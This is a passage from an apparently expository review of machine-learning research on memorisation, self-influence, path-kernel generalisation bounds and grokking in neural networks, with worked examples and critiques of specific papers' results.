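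A low score doesn't rule out memorisation either. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on random halves of a set of questions and answers. Some answers came in five versions, the original and four copies with one word or word fragment replaced. Leaving a record out of training raised the model's loss on it by an average of 1.410 if the record was unique, but by only 0.495 if it had near-duplicates. Yet the model reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely, with an average text-overlap score of 0.363 compared with 0.070 for unique answers. The model had memorised a text from several similar versions, and leaving out one version didn't remove the others.

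### An example's contribution to its own prediction

Memorisation scores take thousands of training runs, while an example's contribution to its own prediction needs only one. If we set x = xᵢ in the formula for gradient flow, the tangent kernel becomes the squared length of the example's own gradient:

$$C_i(x_i) = \int_0^T r_i(t)\, \left\| \nabla_w f_{w(t)}(x_i) \right\|^2 dt.$$

This self-contribution is large if the network had a large error on the example for a long time or if the example has a large gradient. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, uses the corresponding quantity for the example's loss, adding up the squared length of the loss gradient at saved points in training.

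We can work out exactly how self-contribution relates to removal if the kernel is fixed, the loss is squared error and training continues to a perfect fit. Let f₋ᵢ be the network trained without example i. Then

$$y_i - f_{-i}(x_i) = \rho_i \, C_i(x_i),$$

where ρᵢ is the share of the squared length of the example's gradient that no combination of the other training gradients can reproduce. If the gradient is at right angles to all the others, ρᵢ is 1 and the self-contribution equals the change that including the example makes. For either of the two identical mangoes, ρᵢ is 0, which is why removing one had no effect.

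In the ten-example case, ρᵢ is 0.55 for every example. Taking the sign of the output as the predicted class gives the following results.

| Example | Self-contribution | Its output if left out of training | Its output if included | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | −3.45 | 0.9 | −1 | 1 |
| Each correct one | 0.55 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

The self-contribution correctly identifies the mislabelled example, but it is also surprisingly large for the other nine. If all ten labels were correct, each self-contribution would be 0.18. One wrong label triples it for the nine correctly labelled examples, because their residuals persist while the network fits their mislabelled neighbour. Their memorisation scores remain 0, since the network would classify each of them correctly without training on it.

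Ordinary hard examples can have large self-contributions for the same reason. A photograph of a wolf that resembles many photographs of dogs may keep a large residual for most of training, even if the network could eventually learn to classify it correctly from the other wolf photographs. Large gradients can also make an example's self-contribution large. On ImageNet, *Scaling Up Influence Functions* found that the images with the highest estimated self-influence were either mislabelled or ambiguous, with cluttered backgrounds. The two measures should agree best for examples that have unusual gradients and labels that a network trained on the rest of the data would not predict.

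Wrong labels often meet both conditions, and self-contributions are good at finding them. In *f-INE* (2025), which mislabelled 20% of the MNIST digits, TracIn found them better than TRAK and than influence functions, which use the final network to estimate the effect of removing an example. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, TracIn did much better when it included points saved earlier in training. After 100 passes through partly mislabelled digits without regularisation, it ranked a mislabelled digit above a correct one 92.3% of the time with ten saved points and 63.1% with only the last, where guessing would give 50%. By the end of training, the network has probably fitted many of the wrong labels, so their residuals are small.

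Simpler proxies for the memorisation score also rely on how long an example stays hard to fit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes one that averages an example's loss over training. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses the step after which the network always classifies the example correctly. This step correlated well with estimates of the score from random subsets but only moderately with the original leave-one-out score, so late learning is an imperfect sign of memorisation.

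Averaging over many networks can also hide how memorised labels affect a single network. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that, unlike networks that generalise, networks trained on the same random labels from different starting parameters made different predictions for new images.

### Where in the network memorisation sits

Researchers once commonly believed that networks memorise in their last few layers. Feldman and Zhang tested a version of this idea on CIFAR-100 by training the earlier layers once on all the data and retraining only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already placed memorised images close to others with the same label.

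In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the training images wrong labels. One layer at a time, they reset the layer to its starting values and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though those images were left out of the retraining. The other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

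Another test is to switch off neurons (whole channels in convolutional layers) one by one, starting with the most important for a given image, until the network's answer changes. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled CIFAR-10 image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In both cases, the neurons were scattered across layers. A memorised answer therefore depends on fewer neurons, but not on a particular layer.

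Maini and colleagues could also determine in advance where a network would memorise. In their training method, some neurons are always active, and others are active only for particular training images. Switching off the second group after training had these effects on CIFAR-10:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images (share given the wrong label) | 99.3% | 3.1% |
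| Correctly labelled training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| New images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Accuracy on new images rose, whereas removing Feldman and Zhang's memorised images lowered it. The deliberately wrong labels probably explain the difference, since fitting them is harmful. Among the images whose labels had not been deliberately changed, most of those the network lost were unusual, ambiguous, or mislabelled in the original dataset.

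### Removing directions with low average curvature

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss curves under small changes to each image, averaged over training. Unusual and mislabelled images tended to have high curvature, and these measurements closely matched Feldman and Zhang's scores. However, in diffusion models, which generate images, *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that curvature showed when a model had begun to memorise but not how often it copied a particular image.

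Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked instead at how the loss curves as the parameters change, averaged over many inputs. This reverses the pattern, because the directions in parameter space that memorised examples use look flat on average, even though each example's own loss curves sharply along them. Suppose the loss on each of 1,000 examples has a curvature of 1 along some direction. The average is 1. If another direction matters to only one memorised example, whose loss has a curvature of 100 along it, the average is only 0.1.

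When a network trained with squared error fits its training examples perfectly, the matrix of average curvatures has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel matrix divided by the number of examples.

A large language model has too many parameters to compute all these curvatures, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For a table of parameters W in one layer, it needs the average products A = 𝔼[aaᵀ] of the layer's inputs a and G = 𝔼[ggᵀ] of the loss gradients g at its outputs. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, the curvature along uᵢvⱼᵀ is roughly λᵢμⱼ. They rewrote W as

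$$W = \sum_{i,j} \left(u_i^\top W v_j\right) u_i v_j^\top,$$

kept the terms with the largest λᵢμⱼ until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, using curvature estimates from about 20 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text.

The edit reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model continued exactly from 99.9% to 3.4% on one set. On a separate set of famous quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After a rival method, which uses a list of memorised passages to learn what to remove, the model still continued 60.0% of the quotations exactly. The edit computes its directions without such a list, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose the layers. The edit also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary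 text, from 19.04 to 22.84.

Some abilities suffered much more than others.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Editing the model reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on who runs which company but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

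Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or needed precise, rarely used directions to calculate. Low average curvature shows that few inputs depend on a direction, but it doesn't show that the model memorised those inputs. K-FAC may not be essential, since deleting the smallest components of the parameter tables without any curvature estimate worked about as well on the 7-billion-parameter model (3.0% of passages and 17.5% of quotations). This simpler method did worse on the quotations in a smaller model and on an image classifier.

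### Following memorised text through training

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) applied the exact path formula to Pythia, a family of language models whose training data and checkpoints are public. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, continued with exactly the next 32. This tests recitation and does not compare networks trained with and without the passage.

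They split a passage's effect on its own loss at each step into three factors:

$$-\,\|\Phi\| \, \|u\| \cos(\Phi, u).$$

Φ is the passage's loss gradient averaged along the step, and u is the parameter update the passage causes. Memorised passages differed from others mainly in the cosine between Φ and u, called self-alignment. In Pythia-1B, it was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, about 0.25 for rarer memorised passages, and about 0.18 for unmemorised ones. With plain gradient descent and tiny steps, the cosine would be close to 1 for every passage, because Φ and u would come from the same gradient. The differences therefore partly reflect how AdamW rescales the updates.

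The frequent passages needed repetition because updates from other text tended to undo what the model had learned about them. For the rarer memorised passages, those updates had almost no effect on average. These results come from simulated updates that inserted the chosen passages into a batch at each checkpoint and left out momentum.

Self-contributions were largest in the lower layers. To test whether the parameters with the strongest self-contributions mattered, Eichin and colleagues set them to zero. Zeroing a very small share of the parameters stopped nearly all recitation in Pythia-1B and raised the loss on other passages by less than 0.1. The input embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, also had large self-contributions, but removing them damaged ordinary prediction as much as recitation. A large self-contribution in some part of a network therefore doesn't show that the memory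 is stored there.

If editing certain layers stops a network from reciting a passage, that doesn't show the passage is stored in those layers. Merullo and colleagues stopped most recitation by editing late layers, and Eichin and colleagues did so by editing mainly lower ones. Reciting a passage probably requires both sets of layers, so damage to either can stop it.

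## Predicting generalisation from the path kernel

An explanation of generalisation should predict when a network will do well on new data, and how well. Researchers have used the path kernel to bound the gap between training and test loss, to describe the errors that remain after training, and to argue about how networks behave far from their training data.

### The loss path kernel bound

In 2023, Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, derived a bound from a kernel that compares loss gradients instead of output gradients:

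$$K_T(z, z'; S) = \int_0^T \nabla_w \ell(w(t), z) \cdot \nabla_w \ell(w(t), z')\, dt.$$

Here z is an input together with its label, and S is the training set that produced the path w(t). For a network with one output, the quantity inside the integral is the tangent kernel times both residuals, which keeps this kernel symmetric. (Despite the similar name, this is not the loss kernel of Adam and colleagues, which needs only the final parameters.) Under gradient flow on the average loss over n examples,

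$$\ell(w_T, z) = \ell(w_0, z) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_i K_T(z, z_i; S).$$

Every training example has a fixed weight of −1/n. The formula gives the loss on z, so we need the label of z to evaluate it. We therefore can't use the formula for prediction, but it is enough to bound the loss.

The bound considers all the networks that training could have produced from the same initial parameters with a different training set. This family is much smaller than the set of all functions the architecture can compute. To measure its size, Chen and colleagues use Rademacher complexity. We give each training example a random sign, +1 or −1, and look for the network in the family whose losses best match the signs. If some network nearly always matches them well, a low training loss could easily be luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most

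$$2\min(U_1, U_2) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad U_1 = \frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sup_{S'} \sum_i K_T(z_i, z_i; S') + \sum_{i \neq j} \Delta(z_i, z_j)}.$$

B² is an upper limit on how far the training loss falls. The first sum adds up the squared lengths of the examples' loss gradients along a training path, and the supremum is the largest such total over the training sets S′ that could have occurred. Δ is half the difference between the largest and smallest kernel values for a pair of examples across those training sets, so the second sum measures how much the kernel depends on the training set. U₂ measures how much the losses vary within the family. In practice, the researchers replaced it with a simple upper limit, the largest average difference between the losses of two networks in the family.

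The new bound was 0.03 for a network with 100 hidden neurons trained to tell 1s from 7s on 1,000 MNIST digits. An older bound based on the size of the parameters was 140.7, and one for infinitely wide networks was 1.44. The theory assumes a loss between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative.

The 0.03 figure can't include the last term of the formula, which for 1,000 examples is at least 0.055 at any confidence level and about 0.13 at 95% confidence. With that term added, the full guarantee at 95% confidence is about 0.16 or 0.19, depending on whether the 0.03 already includes the factor of 2. This is still a meaningful bound, which is rare for a neural network. But the simplified U₂ depends only on the losses of retrained networks, not on the kernel, so the result supports the path kernel only if U₁ was the smaller of the two.

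The supremum is also hard to compute. Chen and colleagues estimated it by training on 20, 50 or 100 other sampled training sets and taking the largest value. A statistical analysis of such maxima suggested that this value was close to the true supremum. Anyone with that much extra data could measure the test loss directly. The estimate is least convincing for noisy labels. The bound rose with the share of wrong labels, as it should. But if any label can be wrong, the possible training sets include some in which every label is wrong. Twenty random training sets would almost never include one of these, so the true supremum may be much larger than the estimate.

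### Ranking architectures

A quantity can rank networks correctly even if it is too loose or too uncertain to serve as a guarantee. Chen and colleagues simplified the bound by dropping the supremum and Δ and using only the actual training path, then added twice the result to the training loss to get a score. They computed this score for 100 architectures from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of image networks with known final accuracies. After one or two passes through CIFAR-100, the score correlated strongly with the test error at that point and also correlated with the error at the end of training.

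They then used the score to choose one of 100 random architectures, and compared it with the architectures chosen using TENAS and LGA, two earlier methods that also need little or no training.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TENAS | 93.08% | 70.37% |
| LGA | 93.64% | 69.77% |
| Path-kernel score after one pass | 93.68% | 72.02% |
| Path-kernel score after two passes | 93.79% | 72.76% |
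| Best architecture in the collection | 94.37% | 73.51% |

On CIFAR-100, the architecture chosen using the score came within a percentage point of the best possible choice. The advantage on CIFAR-10 was small. The score includes the training loss, and an architecture that fits its data quickly in the first two passes is likely to do well later, so some of the score's success may have nothing to do with the kernel.

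### A bound from the training path alone

The next version of the bound avoids the extra training sets. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, point out that the sum over Δ in the 2023 bound can grow as fast as n², which would make the bound useless for large datasets. They instead work out how far the final parameters can move if one training example changes. Suppose the loss gradients are never longer than G and change no faster than β times the distance moved. The final parameters then move by at most

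$$\frac{2G}{\beta n}\left(e^{\beta T} - 1\right).$$

With enough data and a short training time T, different samples therefore produce almost the same path and almost the same kernel. The main term of the new bound needs only the path that training actually took:

$$\Gamma = \frac{2}{n} \sqrt{L(w_0) - L(w_T)}\; \sqrt{\sum_i \int_0^T \left\| \nabla_w \ell(w(t), z_i) \right\|^2 dt}.$$

The first square root contains the fall in training loss, which can't exceed 1. The second grows when the loss gradients of individual examples stay large for a long time.

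We can calculate Γ for the ten-example case from earlier, with the loss now averaged over the examples.

| Labels | Γ after a perfect fit |
|---|---|
| All ten correct | 0.43 |
| One wrong | 0.91 |
| Five wrong | 1.41 |

Ten examples are too few for a useful guarantee, but the values are in the right order. When all the labels are correct, they lie entirely along the fast direction that the examples share, so the gradients soon shrink. Wrong labels lie partly along slower directions, so the gradients take longer to shrink. Γ is therefore small when the network can fit the labels using structure that many examples share.

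Chen and colleagues found that Γ tracked the gap between training and test loss in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and in a smaller network trained to tell cats from dogs. In the smaller network, both Γ and the gap rose as the researchers randomised more of the labels. Γ therefore depends on whether the labels are real or random, unlike an explanation based only on the architecture.

The plots leave out some terms of the complete bound. For ordinary networks under gradient flow, one of these terms can be of order √(T/n), which doesn't shrink with more data if the training time T grows in proportion to n. With random batches, this term can grow as T/√n. The experiments therefore show that Γ tracks the gap, but not that the complete bound is small for a ResNet.

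The theory also covers a case where a changing kernel helps. Suppose the label is a polynomial of degree p in a single hidden direction of a d-dimensional input. Methods with a fixed kernel need about dᵖ examples. For one two-layer network with a special two-stage training procedure, Γ goes to zero once the number of examples exceeds roughly d^(s/2+2), where s is at most p and depends on the polynomial. If p is 6 and s is 2, the threshold is roughly d³, compared with d⁶ for a fixed kernel. The bound therefore gives a reason why learning features helps, at least for this task.

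The explanation is less complete for real photographs. Γ is small because the network fitted its data quickly and its gradients shrank, which we find out by training the network. The bound is useful because it lets us use this fact about optimisation to make a prediction about new data, but we still need to know why photographs with real labels are so easy to fit.

### The null-space theorem

Guo and colleagues address a different question, which is what kind of error remains when training has finished. They define an operator that applies the tangent kernel K at the end of training to a function g of the input:

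$$(\mathcal{K} g)(x) = \int K(x, x')\, g(x')\, dP(x').$$

P is the true distribution of inputs. If g(x′) is the error at x′, then 𝒦g(x) is proportional to the change in the output at x when the network takes a small step to correct its errors on all possible inputs at once. The null space of 𝒦 consists of the functions for which this change is zero everywhere. Such a step can't reduce an error in the null space, because the corrections cancel or the network has no parameter that would make them.

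The theorem assumes squared error, a smooth network, inputs from a bounded region and training that has settled, meaning the expected loss changes only by an amount proportional to the learning rate. It also uses a smooth random process to approximate training with random batches. Let Δ(x) be the correct output minus the network's output. As the learning rate goes to zero, the probability that Δ lies within any chosen distance of the null space goes to 1. Guo and colleagues conclude that generalisation error comes mainly from the parts of the target function that the kernel can't represent.

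The proof follows the squared error over the true distribution. Leaving out terms that vanish with the learning rate, its central step amounts to

$$\frac{d}{dt} \int \Delta(x)^2\, dP(x) = -4 \iint \Delta(x)\, K(x, x')\, \Delta(x')\, dP(x)\, dP(x').$$

If training has settled, the left side is zero, so the right side must be too. The double integral is never negative, and it is zero only for functions in the null space.

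This step requires gradient descent to minimise the squared error over the true distribution. The proof does write the training loss that way, as an integral over P. But earlier in the same paper, the training loss is an average over N training examples, and that is the loss a real network minimises. When training on this loss settles, we can conclude only that

$$\sum_j r_j\, K(x, x_j) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

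where the sum runs over the training examples. A network that fits its training data perfectly satisfies this equation automatically, because all its residuals are zero. It can be wrong about everything else, as the networks trained on random labels were.

A small example shows how far the conclusion can fail. Suppose inputs have two features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct label is the first feature. We train the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from zero on a single example, (1, 1) with label 1. Training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 with no training error. The model outputs 0 for both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose correct labels are 1 and −1. The error is Δ(x) = 0.5(x₁ − x₂), and applying the operator gives 𝒦Δ = Δ, so the error is far from the null space. The model learns this direction as easily as any other, and adding (1, −1) to the training set would eliminate the error.

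The theorem would apply more directly to training that draws fresh examples from the true distribution at every step. The expected training loss is then the expected loss on new data, so there is no gap to explain. For a finite training set, the proof leaves out the difference between the training examples and other examples, which is what an account of generalisation needs to explain.

The last step of the proof has a smaller gap. It shows that the double integral becomes small, but Δ can still be far from the null space. If an error of size 1 lies along a direction with eigenvalue 0.000001, the double integral is only 0.000001. Ruling this out requires the non-zero eigenvalues to stay above some fixed positive number as the learning rate shrinks, which the theorem doesn't assume. In practice, a network can appear to have finished training while it is still learning some directions very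 slowly.

### Rank gaps

Guo and colleagues also propose a test that uses the actual training examples. They put the output gradients of all the training inputs in a matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent directions among the gradients. They then add the gradients of the test inputs. If the rank rises, there is a rank gap, meaning some test inputs depend on directions in parameter space that no combination of training gradients covers.

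They demonstrated this with a network of six ReLU neurons that learned the line y = 2x + 1 from 100 inputs between 0 and 1.98. Each neuron has a threshold, below which its output is zero. When all six thresholds started at 1, every neuron was active for some of the training inputs. There was no rank gap, and the test loss fell steadily. When one threshold started at 2, that neuron was inactive for all the training inputs, so training never changed it. It became active for test inputs above 2 and added its untrained output to the prediction. A rank gap lasted throughout training, and the test loss stayed higher.

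The test also detects the problem in the two-feature example, where the rank is 1 for the training data and 2 with new inputs included. So it detects an effect of limited data that the theorem doesn't account for. But a rank gap isn't a reliable sign of failure in large networks. The CIFAR10 network of Zhang and colleagues had far more parameters than training images, so its training gradients could cover only some of the possible directions. Almost any new image would produce a rank gap, including the many that the network classifies correctly. Measuring how much of a new image's gradient is uncovered, and how much that part affects the output, would be more informative than checking whether a gap exists.

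A network can also fail to generalise when there is no gap. Suppose the line in the six-neuron experiment became flat at x = 3, a change that no measurement of the training data could reveal. For inputs above 3, all the neurons would be active and the gradients would involve no new directions, but the network would continue the line upwards and be wrong.

### Alignment and unfamiliar images

Kernel-label alignment measures how closely the kernel matches an ideal one that gives high similarity to inputs with the same label and low similarity to inputs with different labels. Guo and colleagues state in their introduction and conclusion that this alignment tracks training progress and correlates with final accuracy across architectures. They don't report the measurement in any of the paper's experiments or figures, so the claim can't yet count as evidence.

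They do report kernel similarities for a few individual points in the task of separating a circle from the disc inside it. The centre of the disc quickly became almost perfectly similar to another point in the disc. Its similarity to a point on the circle, and to one slightly outside the circle, fell towards zero and sometimes became negative. This happened with all four optimisers they tried, and fastest with momentum.

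They also tested networks on unfamiliar images. After a network was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, its gradients formed a separate cluster for each of these digits but not for 5 to 9. Another network was trained on all ten handwritten digits and then had to classify printed ones. Guo and colleagues describe its performance as poor, although it classified 77 of 100 printed digits correctly, according to the results in Morel's talk. It got six out of ten right for 6, 7 and 9, and at least eight out of ten for each of the other digits. Accuracy tended to be higher for digits whose printed and handwritten versions had more similar gradients.

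Gradient similarity gave some indication of which unfamiliar images the network would recognise, which is a modest success for the path kernel. A stronger test would compare gradient similarity with simpler measures, such as pixel or last-hidden-layer similarity, on many more images. Letters had low gradient similarity to all the digits, but a digit classifier has no correct answer for a letter, so that result doesn't show whether similarity predicts accuracy.

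### Filling in shapes

Guo and colleagues interpret these failures as evidence that networks mainly memorise and interpolate within their training data. "Interpolate" can mean combining training residuals, which the path formula does for every input. It can also mean, more interestingly, that networks are right only for inputs that resemble their training data.

In 2022, Courtois and colleagues tested this by asking whether a network can find the exact rule behind its training examples when its architecture allows it. One of their tasks was to recover a filled shape from its outline. A pixel is inside the shape if a line drawn from it to the edge of the image crosses the outline an odd number of times. This rule works for any closed outline that doesn't cross itself, but it depends on parts of the image that may be far from the pixel.

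After training on 10,000 shapes, a U-Net (a convolutional network that turns one image into another) produced output that overlapped with the correct shape by 99.80%. On one harder shape, the overlap was only 51%. This failure shows that the network had not learned a rule that works for every outline, though one shape isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail.

A one-dimensional network built for the task did much better. When it was wide enough and trained on inputs with 10 non-zero entries, its error on inputs with 20 was only about 10⁻⁷, so it was accurate well outside the range of its training examples.

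A linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of an input's 100 entries, and each training input has 10 non-zero entries. If there are enough different training inputs to determine all 100 weights, the fitted model is also exact for inputs with 20 or 100 non-zero entries. This is because the gradients for the new inputs are linear combinations of the training gradients, and the same rule gives the correct output for both.

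The path formula holds for both the U-Net and the one-dimensional network, so it can't by itself determine whether a network extrapolates. That depends on whether the kernel that training produces carries the right corrections from the training examples to the new input. The contrast between the two networks suggests that architecture has a large influence on this, although their tasks also differed. A fairer comparison would train several architectures on the same shapes and use their kernels to predict which would fill in the harder shapes, before checking the results.

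## A network that first memorises and then generalises

Grokking allows a cleaner comparison than the two shape-filling networks because it happens within a single network, with the same architecture and training data throughout. The network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time before it does well. If contributions can distinguish memorisation from shared structure, they should look different before and after this improvement.

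### Addition modulo 113

The usual test case is addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 30% of the 113 × 113 possible problems. It soon got every training problem right, but it did badly on the other 70% until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

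They then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into angles, represents these by their sines and cosines, and combines them using the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. The score it gives to a possible answer c is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

Each cosine equals 1 when c is correct. The network used five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with its own weight αₖ. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still has a cosine of 0.998. Adding all five cosines with equal weights gives 5 for the correct answer and about 1.4 for that wrong one.

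This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. These deletions are good evidence that the network uses the frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues then looked for the same frequencies earlier in training. They measured the loss when they kept only the key frequencies, and the loss on the training problems when they deleted only those frequencies.

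| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss with only the key frequencies | Training loss without them | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit for addition forms gradually while test loss hardly changes. Test loss drops only during cleanup, when the network removes what remains of the memorised solution. The measures that show this depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when grokking would happen.

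### Why the network abandons a solution that works

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. Chatterjee and Zielinski's linear model, which has one feature shared by four examples and one individual feature for each, shows how this could work. Suppose all the labels are 1 and the model has memorised the examples, with a weight of 1 on each individual feature and 0 on the shared one. Weight decay shrinks every weight by 1%, which leaves a residual of 0.01 on each example. The next gradient step raises each individual weight in proportion to one residual, but raises the shared weight in proportion to the sum of all four. As this repeats, the shared weight grows to about 0.8 and the individual weights fall to about 0.2. The outputs stay close to 1 throughout, while the sum of the squared weights falls from 4 to 0.8.

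*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes a similar account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. Their account correctly predicted two new effects. A network that has grokked can go back to memorising if trained further on too little data, and the delayed generalisation can be only partial when the amount of data is intermediate.

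Researchers disagree about whether grokking requires weight decay. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without it or another form of regularisation. But Kaarel and Dmitry, in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, discuss experiments in which well-designed networks for modular addition often generalised straight away without any regularisation. Some of the disagreement is about the word "grokking", which Dmitry uses for any sudden improvement on new data, even one that comes before the network has fitted its training data. Small initial weights can also partly replace weight decay, and the review reports that changing the size of the initial parameters can cause or prevent grokking.

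### Why memorisation comes first

With a fixed kernel, a network learns widely shared structure before individual examples. Grokking seems to reverse this order, probably because the initial kernel has the wrong shared structure for the task.

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, analysed a network with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 29. Each problem enters the network as two lists of zeros with a single 1 marking each number. The first layer's part of the tangent kernel contains the factor x · x′, which counts how many of the two numbers are the same in both problems. In this part, 3 + 5 resembles 3 + 9, which has a different answer, but has a similarity of zero with 6 + 2, which has the same answer. This remains true throughout training. The second layer's part compares the activities h of the hidden neurons:

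$$K^{(2)}(x, x') = \sum_k h_k(x)\, h_k(x'), \qquad h_k(x) = (w_k \cdot x)^2.$$

Training can change the neurons' activities. If the neurons come to respond to the sum a + b, their activities for 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 become similar, and an update for one also helps with the other.

Lin looked for this change in the kernel's eigenvectors. After training, the kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. The first group's eigenvectors contained nearly all of the waves that depend on a single number, with an overlap of 27.5 out of 28 for a. The second group's contained most of the waves that depend on the sum, with an overlap of 26.5 out of 28. Random directions had an overlap of about 1.8.

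The first group was already aligned before training because its alignment follows from the factor x · x′, so an eigenvector that matches a meaningful feature is not always evidence of learning. The second group is more informative because its overlap with the waves for the sum was small at first and rose smoothly, fastest around the start of grokking. Its eigenvalues jumped during the transition. Larger eigenvalues mean faster learning in the fixed-kernel calculation, so it makes sense that the network quickly learned to add once its kernel had changed.

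This fits Kumar and colleagues' interpretation, cited in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026), that a grokking network first trains with a nearly fixed kernel and only later learns new features.

Lin found similar alignment in a transformer. In the run described in most detail, the transformer used only two frequencies, and the five leading eigenvectors of the kernels for several parts of the network had an overlap of about 3.9 out of 4 with the waves at those frequencies. Lin knew in advance which features to look for in these tests, so a test on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, is more relevant to networks whose circuits are unknown. There, the leading kernel eigenvectors matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the main directions of variation in the model's activity did.

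The tangent kernel alone doesn't show which updates training actually made, but the contributions do.

### Contributions during the run

In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin and colleagues computed exact contributions for a transformer that grokked addition modulo 113. Its embedding layer turns the input symbols into lists of numbers, an attention layer combines these, two linear layers process the result, and a decoder turns it into scores for the possible answers. The training set had 4,000 problems and the test set 2,000. The larger number always came first, so no test problem was a training problem with its numbers swapped, such as 3 + 5 for 5 + 3.

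Training accuracy was close to 100% by about step 800, when test accuracy was still near zero. Test accuracy then rose and reached 100% at step 1,939, when training stopped. The network generalised much faster than the one in the earlier experiment, probably because it trained on a larger share of the possible problems and with four times as much weight decay. Weight decay removed 0.4% of every parameter at each step, so a parameter that the gradients no longer maintained would halve in about 173 steps, compared with 693 in the network of Nanda and colleagues.

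The AdamW formula has a separate term for weight decay, so Eichin and colleagues could compare its effect with that of the training examples. Both effects grew from about step 200, peaked near step 1,700 and then declined. Weight decay had the larger effect in the last phase.

The four-example model suggests why the two grow together. At each step, weight decay lowers every output by about 1% and the examples raise it again. Over 100 steps, weight decay contributes about −1 to an output and the examples together contribute about +1, while the output stays close to 1. Large contributions during a plateau can therefore come from maintaining a solution as well as learning a new one.

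Weight decay's own term also understates how much weight decay matters. The residuals that push the model towards the shared feature exist only because weight decay keeps recreating them, but the formula credits the resulting updates to the examples. To find out whether a network needs weight decay to grok, we have to train it without weight decay, as Nanda and colleagues did.

The contributions passed through different layers at different times. During memorisation, the decoder had the largest effect, and weight decay also acted strongly on it. Next, the contributions through the attention and linear layers peaked, and then those through the decoder peaked again. The embedding did not begin to matter until the circuit was forming. Its contributions kept rising slightly until the end of training, while those of all the other layers fell.

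Eichin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers first learn a useful way to represent the problems, and that test accuracy rises when the embedding and decoder align with that representation. They present this alignment as a refinement of the cleanup phase, but the two accounts are closer than that suggests. Nanda and colleagues had already seen mostly the same outer layers, the embedding and the map from hidden neurons to scores, concentrate sharply on a few frequencies during cleanup. The contributions add the order in which the layers changed before that, which Eichin and colleagues could trace without knowing the network's frequencies.

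### Which examples contributed

To see which training problems affected which predictions, Eichin and colleagues plotted the contributions that passed through the decoder, 50 steps at a time, with the problems arranged by a + b. Each training problem contributed to predictions across the whole range at every stage, even while the network was memorising.

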